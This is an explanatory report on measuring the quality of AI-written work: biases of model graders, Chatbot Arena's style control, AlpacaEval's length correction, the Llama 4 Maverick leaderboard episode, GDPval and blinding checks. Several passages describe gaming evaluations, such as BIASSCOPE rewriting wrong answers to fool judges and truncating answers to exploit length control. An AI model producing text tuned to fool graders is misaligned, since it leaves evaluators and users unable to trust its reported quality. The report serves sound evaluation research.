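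The two papers are compatible. Early studies probably exaggerated self-preference by counting ordinary grading errors, but a smaller effect remains in many models, and in a few it is large. Pombal and colleagues also found that on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy or following instructions. Relative to how it scored other models, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, but both Llama models graded their own answers more harshly. A professional report is more like those conversations than like a programming problem, and graders seem most biased on the criteria closest to polish.

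### Graders in 2026 and the corrections that help

Newer graders are much better at spotting right answers. *JudgeBench* is a collection of pairs of answers, one of which is objectively correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the key, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports JudgeBench scores of 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, all of which already have successors.

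*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) concludes that position bias, too, has almost disappeared from the 2026 language models it tested. That study found verbosity bias in all five of its 2026 models, whereas *Reliability without Validity* measured almost none in 21 models (at most 0.010). The second result comes from one set of questions and one definition of a difference in length, and the paper warns against generalising from it. Until somebody runs both tests on the same models, it would be unwise to assume that a new grader ignores length.

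Text optimised for a high score can mislead even a grader that performs well on average. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the wrong answers in JudgeBench to exploit graders' biases, such as overvaluing information because it seems new, while keeping the answers wrong. On the resulting test, four of five strong models did no better than guessing. This is a worst case, since few people who use a chatbot for a memo are trying to deceive the grader. But post-training rewards answers that raters like, so it pushes ordinary AI text somewhat in the same direction.

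Several inexpensive corrections help:

- **Swapping the order** of two texts deals with most position bias.
- **Scoring texts separately** reduces self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found it much stronger in pairwise comparisons than with rubrics or single scores. (GPT-4 graded the answers in the BCG experiment this way.)
- **Writing down criteria first** makes verdicts more stable. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Having models write their own rubric before judging cut reversals between the two orders by 16%.
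- **Using a panel** of models from different companies lowered self-preference and kept accuracy the same or raised it, though some of the bias remained.

A panel of graders can remove only the errors that its members don't share. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested whether changing a text's sentiment would alter language models' verdicts, and found that some rewrites changed the verdicts of almost every model while others changed almost none.

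It is less clear that a model can correct its own bias by reasoning more. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reduce self-preference on the simple instructions, and Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes warning the grader about a particular bias, or having it check its first verdict for that bias and decide again. Both methods require the researcher to know which bias to look for.

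The most general correction is to have people grade a sample of the same texts, as Chen and colleagues recommend. Suppose a model scores 1,000 memos, and people also score 50 from the AI group and 50 from the group without AI. If the model scores the AI group's memos 0.8 points higher than people do, and the other group's 0.2 points higher, it inflates the measured gain from AI by 0.6 points, which the researchers can subtract. The sample has to include both groups because an average over all memos would hide this difference.

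This brings the model's scores into line with human scores, including any bias in them. Feng and colleagues' human graders were also inconsistent in about a third of comparisons on complex tasks. In the caption experiment, an extra 100 characters raised the graduate students' scores twice as much as ChatGPT's, so adjusting ChatGPT's scores to match theirs would have increased the effect of length.

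## Length and formatting in chatbot leaderboards

Public chatbot leaderboards rank models by the votes of ordinary users, so they have to deal with people's preference for longer answers. The best-known leaderboard has offered a statistical correction for length and formatting since 2024.

LMSYS, a group of university researchers, launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. By April 2025 it had collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the voting works. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie, or both bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

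Arena's blinding is nominal because a regular user may still recognise a model by its style, even though Arena filters out votes where an answer revealed its model's identity.

### From votes to scores

The arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also suits sports teams. It gives every competitor a strength:

> probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

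Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once, so two models can be compared even if they were never paired directly, as long as both were paired with some of the same other models.

The difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. Leaderboards usually multiply it by about 174 to get a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time and a lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1. Only differences between scores have meaning, so to keep the scale steady, LMArena (2025) fixed one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points and scored the others relative to it.

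### Adding style to the formula

A model can win votes with better answers or with longer and tidier ones, and the basic formula credits both to its strength. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced *style control*, a statistical adjustment that estimates the effect of length and formatting on preferences and removes it from the comparison:

> log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (style weight × style difference)

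The sum covers four features: the answer's length in tokens, and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the style difference starts as a proportion:

> (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens therefore differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalised these differences to make the weights comparable across features.

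The regression estimates model strengths and style weights together. It can separate the two because the same models meet on many prompts, and the difference in length between their answers varies from prompt to prompt. If models win more often when their answers are unusually long compared with their opponents', length gets a positive weight. The style weights correspond to the weight on polish in the formula for the measured gain.

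Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their battles. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so A leads by 0.405 in log odds, or 70 points. In every battle A writes 650 tokens and B writes 350, a proportional difference of 0.3. If 0.3 is also the standard deviation of that difference across the leaderboard, A is ahead by one unit of length. Let A also be ahead by one unit on each of the three formatting features. With the weights LMSYS estimated in 2024, A's lead shrinks as follows:

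| | Log odds | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Lead from votes | 0.405 | 70 |
| Due to length | −0.249 | −43 |
| Due to lists, headers and bold | −0.074 | −13 |
| Lead after style control | 0.082 | 14 |

With equal length and formatting, the formula predicts that A would win 52% of the time instead of 60%.

### Which models moved in 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression with length alone, with formatting alone, and with both.

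| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Length had by far the largest weight. One extra unit of length would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 56%, while one extra unit of lists would raise it to less than 51%. Adding length to the regression cut the combined weight of the three formatting features by about two thirds, but adding formatting barely changed the weight on length. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headers, so much of the apparent reward for formatting was probably a reward for length.

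The adjustment changed several models' ranks. Models whose scores were too close to separate shared a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Length control | Formatting control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

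The two small models lost the most, which fits the complaint that prompted the analysis. Users had wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. On the arena's harder prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but with both controls its overall rank did not change, and on hard prompts it rose only from 4th to 3rd.

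LMSYS called the formatting effects "second order", which is true of their weights but not of their effect on every model's rank. Controlling for length raised Claude 3 Opus two places, while controlling for formatting raised it eight. A model's score changes by the weight multiplied by how unusual the model's style is, and where many models have similar scores, a change of a few points can move a model several places.

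### Length control for a model grader

AlpacaEval is an automated counterpart of the arena. A model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the grader prefers its answer to the baseline's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrected this win rate for length in two steps.

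"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" fits a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length between its answer and the baseline's, and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate, which estimates how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Unlike Chatbot Arena's adjustment for length, it estimates a separate length weight for each model.

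To test how easily a model could raise its score by writing more, researchers asked several models to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise: win rate | Concise: corrected | Standard: win rate | Standard: corrected | Detailed: win rate | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
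| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was almost three times as high with the detailed prompt as with the concise one. After it, the effect of the prompt nearly disappeared for Mixtral but remained large for Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a model told to be concise can leave out something useful.

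The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. Several open models with very long answers fell eight places, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that the developers of such models had exploited the grader's bias toward longer answers.

The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with the arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The arena is a slightly odd benchmark for this correction because its own scores did not yet control for length. If the improvement is real, GPT-4 Turbo probably gave length more weight than the arena's voters did. In the caption experiment, by contrast, the human graders gave length more weight.

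Correcting for length can also create a new way to game a leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the truncated answers' poor results to their shortness, so the win rate was 25.9% with length control, compared with 3.7% without it. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%.

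### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and the arena's leaderboard ranked it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction noting that Meta's announcement credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

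The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which the model consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operators also promised to change their policies and added the released version to the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reproduces a user's post placing it 32nd.

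The 30-place gap cannot all be attributed to polish, because the two versions were different models and Meta may have changed more than the style. The released version was also stronger than 32nd place suggests, at least on tests with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time.

Voters still favored the experimental version after the story came out. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a release of the leaderboard's code, includes a ranking without style control, based on votes from mid-April to late July 2025, in which the experimental Maverick is still ninth. People did prefer its answers, so the ranking was accurate as a measure of preference, though misleading about the model Meta had released.

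The episode also drew attention to tone and emoji, which the four features do not measure. That month, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added both to the regression, using a language model to sort each conversation's answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With these controls, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in rank, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

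Emoji had almost no effect on votes (a weight of −0.004, compared with 0.238 for length), so although they were the most mocked feature of Maverick's answers, they probably weren't what won the votes. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, so voters weren't simply rewarding cheerfulness. The researchers attribute this to some users asking a chatbot to insult them and being disappointed when it stays polite.

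### How the arena handles style in 2026

Arena still uses style control and publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators made the version without style control the default for search in August 2025, because style affected search votes differently from votes on ordinary chat.

In May 2026 the operators added two more corrections, for battles that begin in the middle of an ordinary chat. Voters in these battles tended to favour the answer on the left, a position bias also found in model graders. Models also had an advantage when the earlier part of the conversation came from the same company. The operators corrected for both as they had for length, by adding a term for each to the regression.

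The rules on submissions are stricter too. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The rules still allow companies to test several variants anonymously and release the one voters like best, which can select for polish.

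Agent Arena, a leaderboard launched in June 2026, relies less on votes. It ranks models partly by what happens while they work, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file or has to ask again. It also counts failed commands, which a model cannot reduce by adding headings. But since October the leaderboard has used a language model to determine which failures were the agent's fault, so some of the measurement still depends on a grader.

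### What the adjustment can get wrong

Style control may remove credit for substance along with credit for polish. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Because longer answers win more often, the regression attributes part of the improvement to length, and the model loses points it deserved.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard on which OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini ranked low, partly because they often returned plain text when other models returned formatted text. Controlling for formatting moved o3 from 9th place to 5th. By contrast with the step-by-step explanation, removing the effect of formatting seems fair here, because a prompt asking for formatting might have fixed the problem. The regression treats the two cases alike because it uses only the counts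 and the votes.

Features that a leaderboard doesn't measure can also bias its rankings. Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because a wait suggests careful thought. Few people would have listed loading time as a style feature, but if it isn't measured, its effect remains in the models' scores. The same is true of a confident tone or smooth transitions, unless they correlate with length.

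The weights are also correlations. On Scale AI's leaderboard, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users may prefer longer answers, or longer answers may contain more substance. LMSYS acknowledged this ambiguity in 2024 and hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Chen and colleagues gave the same warning about tone.

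A style-controlled score therefore estimates which model people would prefer if a few countable features were equal. It doesn't establish that the preferred answers are correct.

### When AI access causes the extra length

In an experiment on AI assistance, using the same method by adding word count to the regression can make the estimate of the treatment effect worse, because the extra length is a result of the treatment.

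Whether to adjust for length depends partly on the question being asked. A leaderboard user may want to know which model is better at a given length, because users can ask any model to write less. Dubois and colleagues define their corrected win rate as the model's effect with length held fixed. An employer wants to know how much AI access improves the work as a whole. If the tool helps people include three more good arguments, the memo gets longer, and the adjustment subtracts some of the benefit.

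Who gets compared is also a problem. In a hypothetical experiment, half the writers are thorough and half are casual. Thorough writers produce 200 more words and score 1 point higher for substance. AI access adds 200 words for everyone and improves substance by 0.4 points. Graders also add 0.2 points per 100 words, regardless of content.

| Writers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 400 words, 4.0 points | 600 words, 4.8 points |
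| Thorough | 600 words, 5.4 points | 800 words, 6.2 points |
| Average | 500 words, 4.7 points | 700 words, 5.5 points |

The measured gain is 0.8 points, twice the true gain of 0.4. The researchers then adjust for length. Within each group, an extra 200 words is associated with 1.4 more points, so the regression attributes 1.4 points to the 200 words that AI added. That leaves an estimated effect of −0.6, and the researchers would conclude that AI makes the work worse. The unadjusted estimate was too high, but it had the right sign.

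At 600 words, the regression compares casual writers who had AI with thorough writers who didn't. Random assignment had made the AI and non-AI groups alike, but matching them on length made them different again. Adjusting for length can also overstate the gain. If the thorough writers in this example wrote 200 words fewer than the casual writers, the adjusted gain would be 1.4 points, even further above the true gain than the unadjusted 0.8.

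This problem affects leaderboards less because each model answers thousands of prompts. The regression can compare a model's long answers with its own shorter ones, against opponents that received the same prompts. In an experiment where each person writes one text, the only possible comparison is between different people. A second text from each person doesn't help if one is written before AI access and the other after it, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment, because AI then also causes the difference in length between the two texts.

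The same objection applies to the BCG researchers' adjustment for spelling and grammar errors, since AI access reduced those errors. The adjustment changed their estimate by only about 5%, so the objection matters little in this case. An adjustment for length could have changed the estimate much more, and the result would have been hard to interpret.

Researchers can safely adjust for the length of a text that each person wrote before getting access to AI. This makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the graders' reward for length. To remove it, researchers need to know how much length alone raises a score, which they could measure in a separate test that varies only length. In the invented experiment, length alone adds 0.2 points per 100 words, not the 0.7 from the regression. Subtracting 0.4 points for the 200 added words would leave the true gain of 0.4.

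## Blind comparisons of professional documents in GDPval

For GDPval, a benchmark released in September 2025, OpenAI paid professionals to compare finished work files from their own field, whereas chatbot leaderboards rely on votes from anyone who visits the site. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The models worked alone, so GDPval doesn't measure how much AI access helps a person. But its graders still had to distinguish substance from polish, in slide decks and spreadsheets as well as prose.

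### How GDPval works

GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP), which OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives as the starting point for choosing tasks. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose up to five occupations that consist mostly of computer work and have the largest total wage bills. This gave 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and concierges, with 30 tasks for each. The published results use a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation.

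Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For each task they supplied a request, usually some reference files, and the finished human version. At least three reviewers then checked the task. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a PDF guide to entering reservations. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

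Other professionals from the same occupation graded the results. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled results, then ranked the results and explained their choice in writing. For each model, the researchers collected three attempts at every task and had three people grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons with the human version.

### From 48% to 85%

OpenAI's usual measure is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's file or called a tie.

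| Model | Reported | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 12.4% |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The April figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The GPT-4o and GPT-5 figures come from TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. TechRadar calls its numbers wins, but they probably include ties, as the paper says Claude's 47.6% does.

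In a 2026 conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues treat a score of 50% as parity with professionals, which is slightly too low. If a model's files were as good as the human ones and graders called 10% of comparisons a tie, the model would win 45% and score 55%, because ties are added to wins. Small gaps between models' scores also mean little. If OpenAI kept the launch design, the typical sampling error on a score near 83% is between 1 and 2.5 points, depending on how similar the verdicts on each task are.

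Even so, the rise since 2025 is far too large to be chance. But the tasks are self-contained and the requests specify what the client wants, so the result doesn't mean that models can do 85% of professional work. The best model scored 12% on *GDPx*, a harder benchmark by Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) that covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading.

GDPval scores can be checked against whether customers use a model more when its score rises. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared score gains with growth in use across departments of its business customers. For GPT-5.6, the correlation was 0.34 over 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. Even a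 stronger correlation wouldn't show whether polish inflates the scores, since customers may like polish as much as graders do.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which reports points instead of a win rate against people. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with 1890 points, ahead of GPT-5.5. The firm's main index, as described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now excludes GDPval-AA. The largest test of office work in that index, AA-Briefcase, uses rubrics to grade task success, analytical quality and presentation quality separately, then combines the grades into one score.

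### Was Claude prettier and GPT-5 more accurate?

Patwardhan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 excelled on aesthetics, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, such as correct calculations. In the version of the paper published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, they instead credited GPT-5 with following instructions. On the poster, they credited it with both accuracy and following instructions.

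The ICLR version also breaks down why models lost. A language model sorted the graders' written explanations into categories, and the table combines these into three groups, shown as a share of all 1,980 comparisons for each model.

| Reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Instructions not followed | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
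| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

These figures barely support the view that Claude was better at presentation and GPT-5 at accuracy. Graders cited factual errors in 53 of Claude's comparisons and 44 of GPT-5's, but Claude had slightly fewer failures to follow instructions. The two models differed most clearly in layout, where graders cited broken formatting 100 times for GPT-5 and 51 times for Claude.

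The results by file type are consistent with this. Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 led on plain text. But different occupations produce different kinds of files, so differences in the models' subject knowledge may also have affected these results. The researchers also ran Claude through its own app to use a new file-creation feature, and some of the better layout may have come from that software.

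The paper's conclusion that "factual errors are relatively rare" needs a caveat, mainly because graders could report only the errors they noticed. The 2% to 3% is therefore a minimum for the share of files with factual errors. The table also leaves out the reasons for most losses. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, but the listed reasons cover only 18 of those 61 percentage points. For Claude they cover 15 of 52. For the other losses, graders gave either no clearly classifiable reason or one outside these categories.

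Some evidence suggests that graders noticed weak content. In a side experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find the relevant data. GPT-5 struggled to work out the missing context, and graders preferred its files less often, even though its prose was presumably as fluent as before. However, the shorter requests also left out formatting instructions, so worse layout may have contributed to the drop.

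### Prompting for better formatting

Many of GPT-5's faults were easy to see. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had formatting errors that the researchers called egregious. They wrote a long prompt telling the model to convert every page to an image, check for cut-off or overlapping text, avoid unusual characters and fix any problems before submitting.

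The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%. The model inspected its files as images in 97% of runs, up from 15%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points, compared with a rise of up to 6.1 points from letting it reason for longer.

The 5-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of polish, because the prompt also asked the model to check that its work was correct and complete. The researchers changed the surrounding software at the same time, giving the model more access to the internet and having GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. These changes could have improved the substance. However, most slide decks still had serious errors afterwards, so fixing them all might have gained more than 5 points.

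The loss categories allow a rough upper estimate of how much formatting affected scores. If GPT-5 had won every comparison it lost for formatting reasons, its score would have risen from 39% to about 45%. If formatting also caused a third of the losses with no listed reason, the same share as among losses with one, the score would have reached about 59%. GPT-5.5 scored 85%, so fixing visible formatting faults can't explain most of the improvement since 2025. This estimate doesn't cover subtler polish, such as a confident tone or apparent thoroughness, which a grader might reward without mentioning it.

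### Could graders tell which file was AI?

The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the files' style or content. They acknowledge in a footnote that graders may have recognised the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

The grading was therefore blind in name only, and the paper reports no test of how often graders correctly guessed which documents were AI-generated. They had more reason to guess than the exam markers at Reading, because OpenAI had told everyone involved what the project was for. Experienced readers can recognise AI prose even without such obvious clues, and recognising it could have raised or lowered the scores.

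### The automated grader

Expert grading is slow, so OpenAI also built a model grader based on GPT-5 and offered it as a public service. It compares two files using a rubric that experts wrote and reviewed. OpenAI measured agreement by scoring each pair of verdicts 1 if they matched, 0 if they were opposite, and 0.5 if only one was a tie. Agreement averaged 65.7% between the model grader and people, and 70.8% between people.

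The five-point gap looks small partly because people agreed so little. Some of their agreement would also occur by chance. GPT-4o won or tied only about one comparison in eight. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked the human file at random seven times in eight would agree 78% of the time. For a model that wins about half of its comparisons, random verdicts would agree only 50% of the time. This helps explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models. The researchers' explanation, that bad files are easier to tell apart from human ones, is probably also true.

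The model grader agreed less with people about files from OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to self-preference. It also lacked some fonts that professionals had used, so some human files were displayed differently than they would be on an ordinary computer. It could not grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for instance because they required internet access or software it couldn't run. The researchers still recommend human experts and do not consider the automated grader a full substitute.

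### What a preference can miss

A client may be right to prefer the better-looking file. The golf club wanted its guide "professionally branded" and suitable for print, and a PDF full of black squares would fail that request even if every step in it were correct. The paper lists structure, style and aesthetics among the things experts consider, so much of what this report calls polish is part of the quality GDPval is meant to measure.

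A grader's preference doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells AI training data, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax exemption on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would lose the exemption if the sale were delayed past August 2027. A grader comparing two tidy memos could easily miss the omission, because everything in the agent's memo is true.

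To look for severe failures, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 files that had lost to the human version. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Another 26% or so were "bad", meaning unfit for use. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human file. In 23% of cases, the new expert thought GPT-5's file was better than the human one.

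GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so losing files rated catastrophic make up nearly 2% of the total. But nobody rated the severity of errors in the files that won or tied, which are the most likely to contain errors the first grader missed. This gap matters more now than it did in 2025, because the same check on GPT-5.5 would skip 85% of its files. The experts didn't rate the human files for severity either, so the 3% can't show whether GPT-5 was more dangerous than a professional. And because only losses got a second look, the 23% covers verdicts that were too harsh on the model, not those that were too kind.

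In the GDPval paper's estimates, a professional's time on an average task costs $361, and reviewing a model's file costs $86. If a professional tries GPT-5 once and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough, the average cost falls to about $306, a saving of $55. The researchers note that this leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If using the model added one serious error that the reviewer missed in every 500 tasks, the saving would disappear once each such error cost more than about $27,500.

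## Study designs that separate polish from substance

GDPval's graders could report only the errors they noticed, and the other studies that rely on graders have the same weakness. The table compares the main cases, and its last column gives the likely error in AI's measured advantage if someone reads the ratings as a measure of substance.

| What graders scored | Graders | Blinding | Polish held constant? | Outcome independent of prose? | Likely error |
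|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang's short professional texts | Professionals in the same field | Nominal | No | No | Too high |
| BCG business case notes | Consultants and business students | Not checked | No | Yes, the right brand | Too high |
| BCG answers to 18 product questions | MBA students, designers, GPT-4 | Not checked | Partly, for single ideas | No | Probably too high |
| Written answers in OpenAI's biology trial | Biosecurity experts | Nominal | No | No | Too high for completeness, unclear for accuracy |
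| Si and colleagues' research proposals | Researchers in the same field | Checked on a small scale | Mostly, by rewriting in one style | Yes, experiments on 43 ideas | Too high before the experiments |
| GRE essays written by AI | Professional raters and e-rater | Nominal for the raters | No | No | Too high from e-rater |
| Chatbot Arena answers | Visitors to the site | Nominal | Afterwards, by style control | No | Too high for long answers, either way once adjusted |
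| GDPval documents, slides and spreadsheets | Professionals in the same field | Nominal | No | No | Unclear |

Only two of the eight rows have an outcome that good prose could not change. People still reviewed the 43 finished research projects, but they could see the experimental results. In both rows, AI led in the ratings, then lost its lead or fell behind on that outcome. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. In the other six rows, the direction of error is an inference from how the graders worked. Better designs could measure it, and some would need few resources.

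### Asking graders to guess the source

*Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments* (2006) reports that blinding failed in a trial of zinc for the common cold because zinc has a distinctive taste. Graders can likewise recognize AI prose. Researchers can check for this by asking graders to guess which texts had AI help.

The question should come after the graders have handed in all their scores, because asking earlier would prompt them to look for clues. *Self-management education for adults with poorly controlled epilepsy (SMILE (UK))*, a 2015 trial protocol, has a similar check, in which assessors guess each patient's group at the end of follow-up.

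Bang's blinding index, which dates from 2004, turns the guesses into one number for each group:

> index for AI texts = (guesses of "AI" − guesses of "human") / all answers
>
> index for human texts = (guesses of "human" − guesses of "AI") / all answers

"All answers" includes "don't know". An index of 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong guesses, 1 means every guess was right, and −1 means every guess was wrong.

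In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), cardiologists reviewed initial readings of heart scans, some from an AI system and others from sonographers, the technicians who perform the scans. The cardiologists also guessed the source of each reading. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives the counts of these guesses.

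| True source | Guessed AI | Guessed sonographer | Didn't know | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | 130 / 1,740 = 0.07 |
| Sonographer | 418 | 573 | 764 | 155 / 1,755 = 0.09 |

The 95% confidence intervals are 0.04 to 0.11 and 0.05 to 0.12, so the cardiologists did slightly better than chance. By a rule of thumb, blinding is good if the index lies between −0.2 and 0.2, or −0.3 and 0.3 on a looser version. Senior radiologists did no better than chance in *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (2025), where the indices were 0.007 and −0.031. But readings of scans contain little prose that could reveal their source, so these results don't show how well blinding would work for memos or essays.

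If "don't know" counts as a suspicion of 0.5, the change in suspicion in the formula for the measured gain is half the sum of the two indices. For the cardiologists this change is 0.08, so a 1-point penalty for suspected AI would lower the measured gain by only 0.08 points. The heavy chatbot users who caught 87% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 6% of human ones would have indices of 0.74 and 0.88, and a change in suspicion of 0.81.

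Either index can mislead on its own. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalyse, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, so the index for that group is 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who received sham acupuncture also thought theirs was real, so the index for the sham group is −0.81, and the two groups' beliefs hardly differed. A grader who suspects AI use in every piece of work would produce the same pattern and would barely distort the comparison.

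The wording of the question also affects how many people answer "don't know". *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (2024) notes that researchers can get more of these answers by telling people to choose that option unless they are quite sure. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* (2012) adds that some people may choose it to seem balanced. Researchers can address this by pressing undecided people to guess. In a statin trial with many undecided patients, 48% of those on the drug then guessed that they were taking it, compared with 44% of those on placebo, so most of them really didn't know.

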